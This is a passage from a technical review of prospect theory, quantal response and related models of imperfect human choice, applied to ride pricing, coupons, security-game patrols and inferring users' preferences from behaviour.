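All of these results come from theory and simulation. The 2019 experiments used a single ride request from San Francisco data.

### Fitting the model to passengers

The 2019 model took its probability weighting and utility coefficients from a survey of 1,142 people in Singapore. Its exponent and loss aversion were the 1992 medians, which describe 25 students' attitudes to gambles with money, but the model applied them to time spent in a car.

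*Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* (Annaswamy and Nair, 2022) reports a survey of 955 people in the Boston area, designed to replace these borrowed numbers. Respondents first chose between public transport, pooled rides and direct rides at various times and prices, which gave the utility coefficients. They then compared an uncertain pooled ride with sure alternatives, and curve fitting gave the parameters that best explained each person's answers.

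The fitted loss aversion had a mean of 20.0 and a median of 11.9, several times the 1992 figure. When the same people answered questions about money lotteries, their median ratio of gain to loss was 1.03, so about half of them showed almost no loss aversion over money.

The λ of 20 is hard to interpret even by itself, because it depends on the units in which gains and losses are measured. In the 1992 estimates, gains and losses had the same exponent, so a loss weighed 2.25 times as much as an equal gain whatever its size. In the Boston survey, the mean exponents were 0.22 for gains and 0.36 for losses. With these exponents, a loss of one unit weighs 20 times as much as an equal gain, but a loss of a tenth of a unit weighs only about 15 times as much. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) identifies further technical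 restrictions on using such functions to represent loss aversion at the reference point.

The fitted weights for losses are also strange. At the mean estimate, a 5% chance of a bad outcome counts as 31% and a 95% chance as 51%. People may be this insensitive to the odds of a delay, or they may have paid little attention to the percentages in a long questionnaire.

Nair's slides on the same project, *Estimation of Cumulative Prospect Theory-based passenger behavioral models for dynamic pricing*, show a different fit that penalises extreme parameters, with the annotation "No loss aversion?" beside the result. The loss aversion estimate goes from 20 to possibly no loss aversion depending on the fitting method, so it is not yet a measurement of how passengers behave. Nair also lists the reference point as an unresolved problem. For a lottery it is $0, but for a trip it could be the average pooled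 ride or the sure alternative, and the analyst has to pick one before fitting anything else.

A platform can partly avoid the problem by correcting the fare as it goes. In one of Nair's two designs, a controller changes the fare whenever acceptance misses the target. In the other, it revises the passenger's parameters and recalculates the fare. The first design can find a workable fare even when the user model is wrong, but it doesn't show why passengers accept it.

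Other papers don't use prospect theory. *Joint pricing and matching for dynamic high-capacity ride-sharing considering passengers' choice uncertainty* (2026) surveys people in cities including Shenzhen, Chengdu and Hong Kong on what discount they would need to accept a detour, then fits a simple curve to the share who would accept at each discount. For a detour that adds 40% to the travel time, acceptance rises with the discount, but more slowly as the discount grows. The curve doesn't require a reference point or loss aversion, but it can't predict what would happen if the app started to show a competitor's fare next to its own.

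### Who sets the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman divide a choice into framing, in which a person forms a picture of the options, and valuation, in which she applies the value function and the weights. They give equations only for valuation, and write that "no formal theory of framing is available". The reference point is set during framing, so the modeller has to supply it, even though the theory describes in detail how people treat gains and losses relative to it.

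A platform controls much of what might settle that number: the fare it shows first, the alternatives it lists and the arrival time it promises. For the $10 pooled ride, the model gives these acceptance rates:

| Reference point | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| UberX | 13% |
| Pooled ride, on time | 23% |
| Pooled ride, average | 26% |
| Pooled ride, late | 31% |

If passengers take the quoted arrival time as their reference, an app could raise acceptance from 23% to 31% by quoting the later time, with no change to the fare or the journey. Some passengers will still compare the ride with UberX, and finding out whether passengers use the quoted time as their reference requires empirical evidence beyond the model.

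Past prices can also set the reference point. In the pricing simulator of *Estimating Dynamic Infinitesimal Policy Effects under Sequential Unconfoundedness* (2026), a high price reduces demand now but raises the customer's reference point, which makes later prices look better.

Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov (2025), in *Personalized Promotions in Practice*, studied coupons at a large American online retailer of home goods, which emails each customer a daily coupon for 10% to 20% off. Their algorithm predicts how much a bigger coupon would raise each customer's chance of buying, then sends the coupon with the highest expected revenue. One of the best predictors was the largest coupon the customer had received in the past seven days. Customers who had recently received a big discount responded less to the next one.

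In a test on 20 million customers, the algorithm raised revenue by 4.5% compared with the retailer's old method. The old method sorted customers into rough groups, so most of the gain could come from better targeting rather than from reference points.

Baek and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 150,000 customers who received random coupons for 11 days. They compared purchase rates after a run of only small coupons with those after a run that included a large one. With five-day runs, the purchase rate was higher after only small coupons, by 70% when the new coupon was small and by 56% when it was large. With three-day runs, it was 7% higher when the new coupon was small and 1% lower when it was large.

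The larger effects deserve caution. Fewer than one customer in a thousand bought anything on a given day, and the chance of getting five small coupons in a row was only 1 in 32. If the run had to fall within the 11 days, the five-day figures are probably based on a few dozen purchases. The three-day comparison, which has the most data, shows the smallest effect.

Baek and colleagues also worked out what a seller should do if customers remember the best discount of the past ℓ days. The best policy is a repeating cycle in which the seller keeps a discount for ℓ days after lowering it, so that customers forget the better one, but for only one day after raising it. With a three-day memory, one cycle could be 15%, 15%, 15%, 12%, 12%, 12%, 20%. The retailer instead deployed an algorithm that considers only the next day's revenue.

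Loss aversion can work against such cycles. Baek and colleagues note that earlier theorists showed a seller does not need to vary its prices over time when customers are loss-averse or weigh gains and losses equally. The harm from each price increase then cancels or outweighs the benefit of the cut that follows. A pricing engineer would therefore need to know λ as well as the reference point, and the Boston survey shows how hard λ is to estimate.

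### Prospect theory as a training objective

In ride pricing, the theory predicts what a user will do. Other researchers have used it as the quantity that a learned system maximises.

A reinforcement learner normally maximises its expected reward. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2016) replaces the expectation with the cumulative prospect-theory value. This makes learning harder because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank, so the learner needs the whole distribution of rewards. The method runs a policy many times, sorts the results and applies the weights to the sorted list. It then makes small random changes to the policy's parameters to estimate how to adjust them to increase the value.

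Prospect theory has been tried in a controller for simulated traffic lights. The controller uses it to estimate how drivers would feel about their delays, since they make no choices for the controller to predict. It is questionable whether a traffic controller should copy people's distorted judgements. If drivers exaggerate a 1% risk of a long jam, the controller will lengthen ordinary journeys to avoid it.

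Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models, borrows less of the theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO* to learn from single replies marked good or bad, because other methods needed pairs of replies to the same prompt. KTO scores a reply by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. The reference point is an estimate of the average score. Training pushes the scores of good replies above that point and those of bad replies below it, following an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

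KTO has no probability weighting, and by default it has no loss aversion either, because it weights good and bad replies equally. The KTO paper recommends changing the weights mainly when the data contain many more replies of one kind than the other. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat methods that learn from pairs of replies. This result supports the training method but is little evidence of how people judge replies.

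Later work suggests that the prospect-theory curve isn't essential. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains on the same kind of good-or-bad labels as KTO, but with an ordinary classification loss and a shifted reference point. It performed about as well as KTO on a standard dataset of paired replies. The experiments did not vary loss aversion separately, so its effect could still differ between datasets.

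### How well the theory holds up

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the questions from the 1979 prospect theory paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced 94% of the results, though the effects were often weaker. The replication doesn't test the 1992 equations or their parameters.

Loss aversion is more controversial. Gal and Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses don't generally have more impact than gains, and that supposed examples often have other explanations, such as a preference for leaving things as they are. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of about 2, close to the 1992 figure.

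In *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, Walasek and Stewart (2015) offered people even chances of winning one sum or losing another, and varied the range of sums. People who saw gains up to twice as large as the losses behaved as if loss-averse. The effect disappeared when the ranges were equal, and reversed when the losses had the wider range. If a platform estimates the loss-aversion parameter λ from its own offers, the estimate may therefore reflect the range of offers it has made.

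Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence for probability weighting comes from noise in people's choices. In the classic demonstration, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but when both chances are a quarter as large, most prefer the $4,000 gamble. This switch is inconsistent with expected utility theory. But under the logit rule, smaller chances also mean smaller differences in expected utility, so choices move towards an even split and many individuals switch by accident. Logit noise alone can't turn one majority into the opposite majority, however. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of this kind.

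That result is now in question as well. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) models a person whose probability weighting is undistorted apart from random variation. A common test of such a person's valuations is biased against finding the effect whenever the probability in the gamble exceeds about 37%, as it did in 10 of the 15 cases in the 2024 experiment. A suitable test of choices is unbiased under similar assumptions. The valuation experiment was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, but the analysis does not establish how large the effect is.

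*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) proposes that the weighting curve arises because people represent probabilities imprecisely, with more precision near 0 and 1, and combine these representations with what they expect from experience. If so, the curve should shift when people get used to a different range of probabilities, so γ could change with experience of a service.

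Once the reference point is fixed, prospect theory values each option independently of the alternatives. The largest comparison of models found a problem with this structure. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and fitted neural networks under different constraints. In the most accurate models, the value of a gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair.

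## Planning against people: tests in security games

A model can predict people's choices well and still lead to bad decisions, because some errors do more harm than others. Experiments with security games measure that harm. An algorithm commits to a random patrol, people see the odds that each target is guarded and choose one to attack, and the experimenters add up the defender's wins and losses. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they know what each side can gain or lose at every target.

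The games model real patrols. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes ARMOR, which schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns US air marshals to flights. Both programs assume an attacker who observes the patrol strategy and responds perfectly.

### One guard and two targets

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. Here the leader is the defender, who commits to a probability $x_t$ of guarding each target t. The attacker knows these probabilities but not where the guards will be today. An attack on target t has the expected value

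$$U_t = x_t P_t + (1 - x_t) R_t$$

where R is the attacker's reward if the target is unguarded and P is the penalty, a negative number, if a guard is there.

Suppose one guard can protect either target A or target B. At either target, the attacker wins 5 if the guard is absent and loses 5 if the guard is present. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack on A, 2 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed one. If the guard is at A with probability x, the attacker's expected payoff is 5 − 10x from attacking A and 10x − 5 from attacking B.

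A perfectly rational attacker chooses A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above. The defender much prefers an attack on B, and x = 0.5 is the smallest value that allows one. At that value the attacker is indifferent, and the standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Under this assumption, the defender's expected loss is 1. Korzhyk and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that the defender can usually break the tie by changing the patrol slightly.

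That works only if the attacker notices slight differences. Under the logit rule, an indifferent attacker chooses A half the time, and the defender loses 3 on average. Raising x to 0.51 reduces the loss only to 2.8. To find the best patrol against this attacker, the defender minimises

$$10(1-x)\,q + 2x\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(10-20x)}}$$

where q is the probability of an attack on A. With β = 0.76, a value that researchers fitted to people in such games, the best x is about 0.69. Only 5% of attacks then go to A, and the average loss is 1.47.

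### A behavioural model or a bound on losses

In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues gave algorithms for computing patrols against attackers who follow either prospect theory or quantal response, and tested the patrols on human players. In the game, three guards protect eight gates, modelled on the terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player sees each gate's rewards, penalties and probability of being guarded, then attacks one.

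The patrol based on quantal response, called BRQR, became the leading method. This may be because prospect theory alone changes how an attacker values each gate but still assumes the attacker always chooses the best one. A patrol based on it can therefore do badly when an attacker chooses a gate that is almost the best, as in the two-target example. However, the evidence was narrow because the experiments covered at most ten sets of payoffs.

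A year later, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed MATCH, which has no model of human error. MATCH assumes that the attacker aims for the best target, but if the attacker picks a worse one, it limits the defender's extra loss to k times what the attacker gives up. (Pita and colleagues call this factor β, but it is unrelated to precision.) At k = 0 the patrol minimises the worst-case loss, and at very large k it is the standard solution.

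In the two-target example with k = 1, MATCH puts the guard at A with probability 0.625. An attacker who chooses A instead of B then gives up 2.5, and the defender loses exactly 2.5 more.

| Patrol | Guard at A | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to a quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a perfect attacker | 50% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MATCH | 62.5% | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| Assumes a quantal attacker | 69% | 1.38 | 1.47 |

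MATCH does almost as well as the quantal patrol against the quantal attacker without any estimate of β.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in 8,823 games played by 363 people recruited online, who earned or lost 15 cents a point in a sample of their games. Across 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and BRQR in 6, and the two did not differ significantly in the other 52.

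Quantal response also predicted the attacks badly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 sets. Even in the 17 sets that passed, BRQR won only three times, so passing the test didn't guarantee a good patrol.

A better β might have helped, so Pita and colleagues estimated it separately for 15 sets of payoffs and got values from 0.01 to 1.39. When 41 people played against the recalculated patrols, MATCH still won in 8 sets and BRQR in none, and the test rejected the predictions in all 15. The retest put BRQR at a disadvantage, because all 15 sets came from the 42 that MATCH had already won. But the wide spread of estimates is still a problem, and β was no more stable here than in the earlier laboratory games.

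### Replacing expected value

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the logit rule and replaced the expected value with a weighted sum of what the player sees:

$$\hat U_t = w_1 x_t + w_2 R_t + w_3 P_t$$

This model is called subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR. People who glance at eight gates may follow a rough rule like this, even though it looks wrong as a theory of gambling, where a probability should multiply a payoff.

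Data from 33 people in ten games gave weights of −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, with the precision set to 1. With these weights, ten percentage points more coverage reduces the odds of attack on a gate by 63%, whatever the gate's reward and penalty. Under the expected-value model with β = 0.76, the same increase reduces the odds by 20% at a gate with a reward of 2 and a penalty of −1, and by 78% at one with a reward of 10 and a penalty of −10.

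SUQR's predictions passed the statistical test in 51 of 100 sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. A version with the defender's payoffs as two extra features passed in 44. Nguyen and colleagues then compared patrols computed from SUQR with those from MATCH. The table counts significant wins over 22 sets of payoffs. The whole study involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

| Players and game | SUQR patrol better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
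|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Same, with MATCH improved using SUQR | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH measures the attacker's losses with SUQR's utility and sets its factor k by simulating SUQR attackers. It closed most of the gap, so much of the SUQR patrol's advantage seems to come from a better description of how people value targets, which helps whether or not the planner also predicts attack probabilities.

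The experts were 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. They were somewhat more precise than the online workers, with a fitted β of 0.91 against 0.77. Even so, the patrol designed for a perfect attacker did worse than the SUQR patrol in all 22 sets, significantly in 19. The result shows that expertise doesn't remove noise from this task, but it is weaker evidence about real attackers because the experts were playing for points on a screen.

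The last two rows cover a larger game, with 24 targets and nine guards. Weights from the eight-target game still worked, but weights fitted to the larger game worked better. Refitting changed the weight on coverage from −9.85 to −15.29.

### Training for the payoff

Designers normally fit a model to predict attacks as accurately as possible, then compute the best patrol against the predicted attacks. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, instead trained the model directly to improve the defender's payoff. A neural network predicts the attacks, an optimiser turns the prediction into a patrol, and training adjusts the network to increase the patrol's estimated payoff.

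In their example of why this can help, the defender has one guard for three targets that matter equally to it. The attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best patrol splits the guard evenly between the first two. An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leads to the same patrol, even though it wrongly gives the third target no value. A much smaller error that moves a little value from the first two targets to the third leads to a worse patrol.

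To train this way, the designer has to know how attackers would have responded to patrols they never faced. SUQR makes this possible because it separates the effect of coverage from the attractiveness of the target. The designer can estimate each target's attractiveness from how often people attacked it, then change the coverage in the model to predict how they would respond. This relies on people's choices being noisy, since an attacker who always chose the best target would reveal only which target that was.

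Perrault and colleagues tested the method on Nguyen and colleagues' data, which cover 44 games with 8 targets and 44 with 24, with 30 to 45 attacks per game. The game-focused network predicted attacks 2% to 20% worse than the ordinary method, measured by cross-entropy, but usually led to better patrols. The improvement in patrols was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. The largest reported improvement was 66%, with 24 targets and one attack per game to learn from. With 8 targets and fewer than ten training games, the ordinary method did better.

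The percentages appear to compare gains over a patrol that treats all targets as equally attractive, so they can be large even when both gains are small. Nobody played against the new patrols either. Perrault and colleagues used the old attacks to calculate the payoffs, assuming that coverage affects people as SUQR describes.

In simulations, the game-focused network made smaller errors on targets that mattered to the defender's payoff and larger errors on the rest. With more data or fewer features per target, the ordinary method caught up, because it could then predict all the targets well.

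### Attackers who learn from earlier rounds

Poachers set snares repeatedly, and one who has just lost a snare may not return to the same kind of place. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes SHARP, a model of repeated play based on experiments with people. People who had succeeded at a target tended to attack similar ones in the next round, and those who had failed tended to avoid them.

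In each round, SHARP scores each type of target as successful attacks minus failed ones, divided by the total number of attacks. Six successes and two failures give a score of 0.5. The average over all rounds measures how attractive that type has become. As the average rises, the model puts more weight on the number of animals at such targets and less on the guards and the distance. For types that attackers have not yet faced, it uses scores from the most similar types.

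The experiments also exposed a fault in SUQR. When researchers fitted it to these data, the weight on coverage came out positive, as though people liked guards. In fact they avoided heavily guarded targets and attacked those with moderate to very low coverage. SHARP deals with this by passing coverage through a curve:

$$f(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

With δ = 1 and γ = 2, chosen here for illustration, a 20% chance of meeting a guard counts as 6% and an 80% chance as 94%. The fitted curve had this shape, the reverse of the prospect theory curve, in which people exaggerate small chances. A probability curve estimated from money gambles may therefore adjust probabilities in the wrong direction when applied to another task.

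Adaptation also limits what a defender can learn in advance. De Nittis and Trovò describe a method for learning an attacker's utilities from the responses to only three patrol strategies, given enough observations of each. But the method assumes the attacker's preferences stay the same while the defender is learning.

Planners of wildlife patrols face the same difficulty with much less information. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2021) lists PAWS, a patrol planner in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, among the deployed systems. Perrault and colleagues describe anti-poaching data that covers tens of thousands of locations, with about 20 features for each, such as animal counts and distance to the park's edge. Rangers can patrol only a small part of a park each day. They learn about poachers mainly from the snares they find,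 so a higher snare count could mean more poaching or a better search. This makes it much harder to tell whether a patrol worked than in the gate game, where the computer records every attack.

### Insurance against a wrong model

Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2021) say in *Anchoring Theory in Sequential Stackelberg Games* that none of the popular models of attackers' errors is widely accepted as the leading one. Żychowski and Mańdziuk avoid choosing a model by training a neural network to predict the defender's payoff from the patrol alone. Their method outperformed existing methods against simulated attackers with several kinds of bias, but it learned from 5,000 examples per game, while the human experiments recorded about 45 attacks per game.

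*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) instead tests how well a quantal-response plan performs when its model of the attacker is wrong. In its simulations, a defender places decoys in a computer network and an attacker chooses a machine. Many machines are copies of each other, so ties are common. In one network of 16 machines, the plan for a perfect attacker leaves five targets exactly tied. The standard calculation gives the defender −76.92 because it assumes the attacker picks a target that suits the defender. A quantal attacker spreads attacks over all five, and the defender gets about −77.45.

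Rahman and colleagues varied both the β that the defender assumed and the attacker's true β, and the quantal plan beat the standard plan in all 144 comparisons. In the network above, the advantage was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1% of the total loss. Under an older scoring system for vulnerabilities, the same kind of tie made the standard plan about 17 points worse. Rahman and colleagues also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 configurations, which are hard to reconcile with the small differences in the main results.

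The harder test included attackers who don't follow the logit rule. Rahman and colleagues tested one plan, with β fixed at 2, against 18 attackers, some of them logit attackers with other values of β. It did better than the standard plan against 12 attackers, about the same against two and slightly worse against four. The losses, of 0.12 to 0.24 points, came against attackers who usually or always chose the single best target. The largest gain was 1.08 points, against an attacker who settled near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. This supports the idea that the plan risks small losses for larger possible gains, at least in simulated games with a single attack. The test didn't examine how people respond to decoys or whether they learn to spot them.

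### From attackers to ordinary users

The finding about ties probably carries over best. An optimiser that assumes people choose perfectly tends to push them to indifference because, under that assumption, it gains the most there. For example, a pricing engine might set a fare just below the most that a passenger would pay. Under the logit rule, she refuses almost half the time. A lower fare could earn more, for the same reason that the defender in the two-target example does better by guarding A 69% of the time.

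The fitted parameter values carry over much less well. The precision β varied with the payoffs, and SUQR's weights varied with the players and the number of targets. A platform that changes the length of its slates should expect to refit its user model, even if its users' tastes stay the same.

Known payoffs also made prediction easier than it would be with ordinary users. Players saw every reward, penalty and probability on the screen, and standard quantal response still predicted their choices badly. A platform has to infer its users' valuations from the same choices it wants to predict. MATCH needs no choice rule, but a platform would still have to know its users' utilities to calculate the bound, which depends on how much a person gives up by choosing a worse option.

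The planner's objective matters too. In a security game, the planner is meant to exploit the attacker's mistakes. If a recommender's user model were likewise trained to maximize the planner's payoff, in this case engagement, it would be most accurate about the choices that affect engagement. It could be badly wrong about which videos a user regrets watching, and training would correct this only if her regret reduced engagement.

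## What can be inferred about users from imperfect choices

Unlike the experimenters in the security games, a platform has only a log of what people did, and must infer from it what they want. The usual methods for this inverse problem are called inverse reinforcement learning. They estimate a person's reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it.

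Most methods assume the logit rule and fit it by maximum likelihood. A user who picks the worse of two videos 70% of the time on impulse then appears to prefer it. At β = 1, that video's estimated utility is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other's. More data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

A system could try to account for a user's mistakes by inferring how she decides as well as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which contains all her reasoning and biases. The planner turns R into her behaviour b, so that p(R) = b, and an observer sees only b.

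Suppose someone watches another episode every night at midnight. All of these explanations fit:

| How she decides | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly by day, gives in to impulse at night | To get enough sleep |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Watching is worth 1, going to bed 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Watching is worth −1, going to bed 0 |
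| Watches an episode whatever she wants | Nothing |

A user's behaviour alone cannot identify her reward function, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot resolve the ambiguity.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than a bare description of that behaviour. The pairs in the last three rows of the table each add only a line or two of code to such a description, so they are among the simplest explanations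 possible.

The first row probably needs a longer program, because a full account of her planner has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part without proving it. They point out that people from different cultures disagree about which choices are irrational, and that one person's answer can change with the order of the questions.

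Another of their results doesn't depend on that argument. If we reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, she wants to be tired tomorrow and her planner works against her wants as effectively as the original worked for them. The reversals cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program grows by only a few symbols. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't establish whether she wants sleep or wants to avoid it. The earlier problem of separating β from the scale of utility was much less serious, because it left the order of her preferences intact.

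An explanation's simplicity also depends on the programming language it is written in, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of a function, have short programs.

People often agree when they guess what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. A learned system needs such assumptions too, and it cannot get them from behavioural data, however much it has. The logit rule is one candidate, so it matters how much harm it does when it is wrong.

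### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose a user chooses each evening between a funny clip, worth 1 to her now, and a language lesson, worth nothing now and V later. V is 3, but the system initially assigns equal probability to 3 and 0. The user is short-sighted and ignores V when she chooses. With β = 1, she picks the clip 73% of the time, so over ten evenings she might watch seven clips and take three lessons.

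If the system assumes she is noisily rational, it predicts that someone with V = 3 would pick the clip only 12% of the time. After the ten evenings, it puts the odds that V is 0 at about 9,300 to 1. It would have done better to ignore the data, which would have left it at even odds. A system with the correct model would also stay at even odds, because a short-sighted user behaves the same way whatever V is.

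Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They changed the standard equation for the long-run value of an action, one piece at a time, to simulate people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and so on. Each simulated person acted in small random environments with ten situations and two actions. They then calculated how much probability an observer should give to each of 64 possible reward functions.

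The type of bias mattered much less than whether the observer modelled it correctly. Treating a biased person as noisily rational could lead to worse estimates than having no data. A roughly correct model often avoided most of this error. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength was enough, and even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

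All the people in these experiments were simulated because researchers need to know a person's true reward function to score an estimate of it. Throughout this subject, researchers who study real people have to infer that function from behaviour or answers, using the same kind of assumptions they want to test.

No user model will be exactly right, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the estimate of the user's preferences. They measure the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability for an action to the model's. For any dataset with actions on a continuous scale, the paper shows how to construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the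 squared error in the estimated preferences exceeds half its largest possible value.

The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. On a continuous scale those points have almost no probability, so the person and the model hardly differ overall, but the estimate depends entirely on them.

Real biases are unlikely to line up with a dataset in this way. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for better-behaved cases:

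$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ* stands for the person's true preferences, $\tilde\theta$ for the estimate, and D for the average KL divergence over the situations she encounters. The constant c is larger when her choices depend more sharply on her preferences. With c = 0.5 and D = 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04.

The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one option becomes more valuable to someone, she must not return to another she had begun to abandon. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition.

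This bound guarantees nothing for the short-sighted language learner, because her choices don't depend on V and c is therefore zero. The model's error is also large, with D at about 1. Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one set of preferences fits the data best. Their result therefore applies only once other assumptions have resolved the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

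Some of the evidence for the reassuring result comes from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The task was to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots could easily place the pad too close to the middle.

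Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten people, then moved the assumed model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this network. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the model improved. But each step led directly towards the correct model, and an engineer revising a user model can't be sure of moving in the right direction.

### How a known bias can help

A biased person's choices can reveal more about her preferences than a perfectly rational person's would, if the observer knows the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver changing lanes, with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars in every case. One who planned only three steps ahead did the same unless she cared a lot about speed, in which case she went off the road to overtake the car in front. Observing the short-sighted driver removed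 half of the uncertainty about her reward function, while observing the far-sighted driver removed less than 1%.

Noise can help for a similar reason. If β is known, how often a noisy chooser picks one option over another shows how much better it is, not just that it is better.

Wu and colleagues prove that in a Stackelberg game, a leader who has m actions and can see the follower's exact choice probabilities can recover everything about the follower's utilities that affects its choices by playing m suitable strategies. This holds however many options the follower has. If the follower is perfectly rational instead, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

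Learning from the follower's mistakes can be valuable to the leader. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the follower has one option worth 1 and another worth 0.9, whatever the leader does. A leader who expects a perfect maximiser, which never takes the worse option, would choose an action that earns 1.1 if the follower takes the better option but loses 99 otherwise. With β = 7.6, one of the estimates from human experiments, a person takes the worse option 32% of the time, and the leader loses about 31 on average. The leader's other action would have earned about 32.

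These benefits depend on knowing the bias. Wu and colleagues treat β as given, but in the security games β varied widely with the payoffs.

### Longer sessions that users value less

The two-system model of Kleinberg and colleagues shows what a platform can miss when it leaves out a single bias. As before, q is the chance after each video that the user's deliberate side still wants more, p is the chance that her impulsive side keeps her watching, v is the average value of a video and W is the value of her time elsewhere. The expected value S and length T of a visit are

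$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expected value is negative, she stays away and both numbers are zero.

Swapping p and q leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. On average, a user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 wants ten videos and watches eleven, while a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 wants two and also watches eleven. If both keep visiting, their session lengths can't be used to tell them apart, although the user who wants only two videos must value those two highly to come back.

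A platform can't set p and q directly, so it changes features of its content, such as the length or topic of videos, and sees what happens to engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the combinations of p, q and v that the available content allows. In one of their examples, content that appeals more to the user's impulsive side is also somewhat better. The table uses invented numbers for this case, with q = 0.9, W = 1 and v = 1.2 + 0.4p.

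| p | Average session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 videos | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 11 videos | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 14 videos | 1.2 |
| 0.84 | 15.3 videos | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

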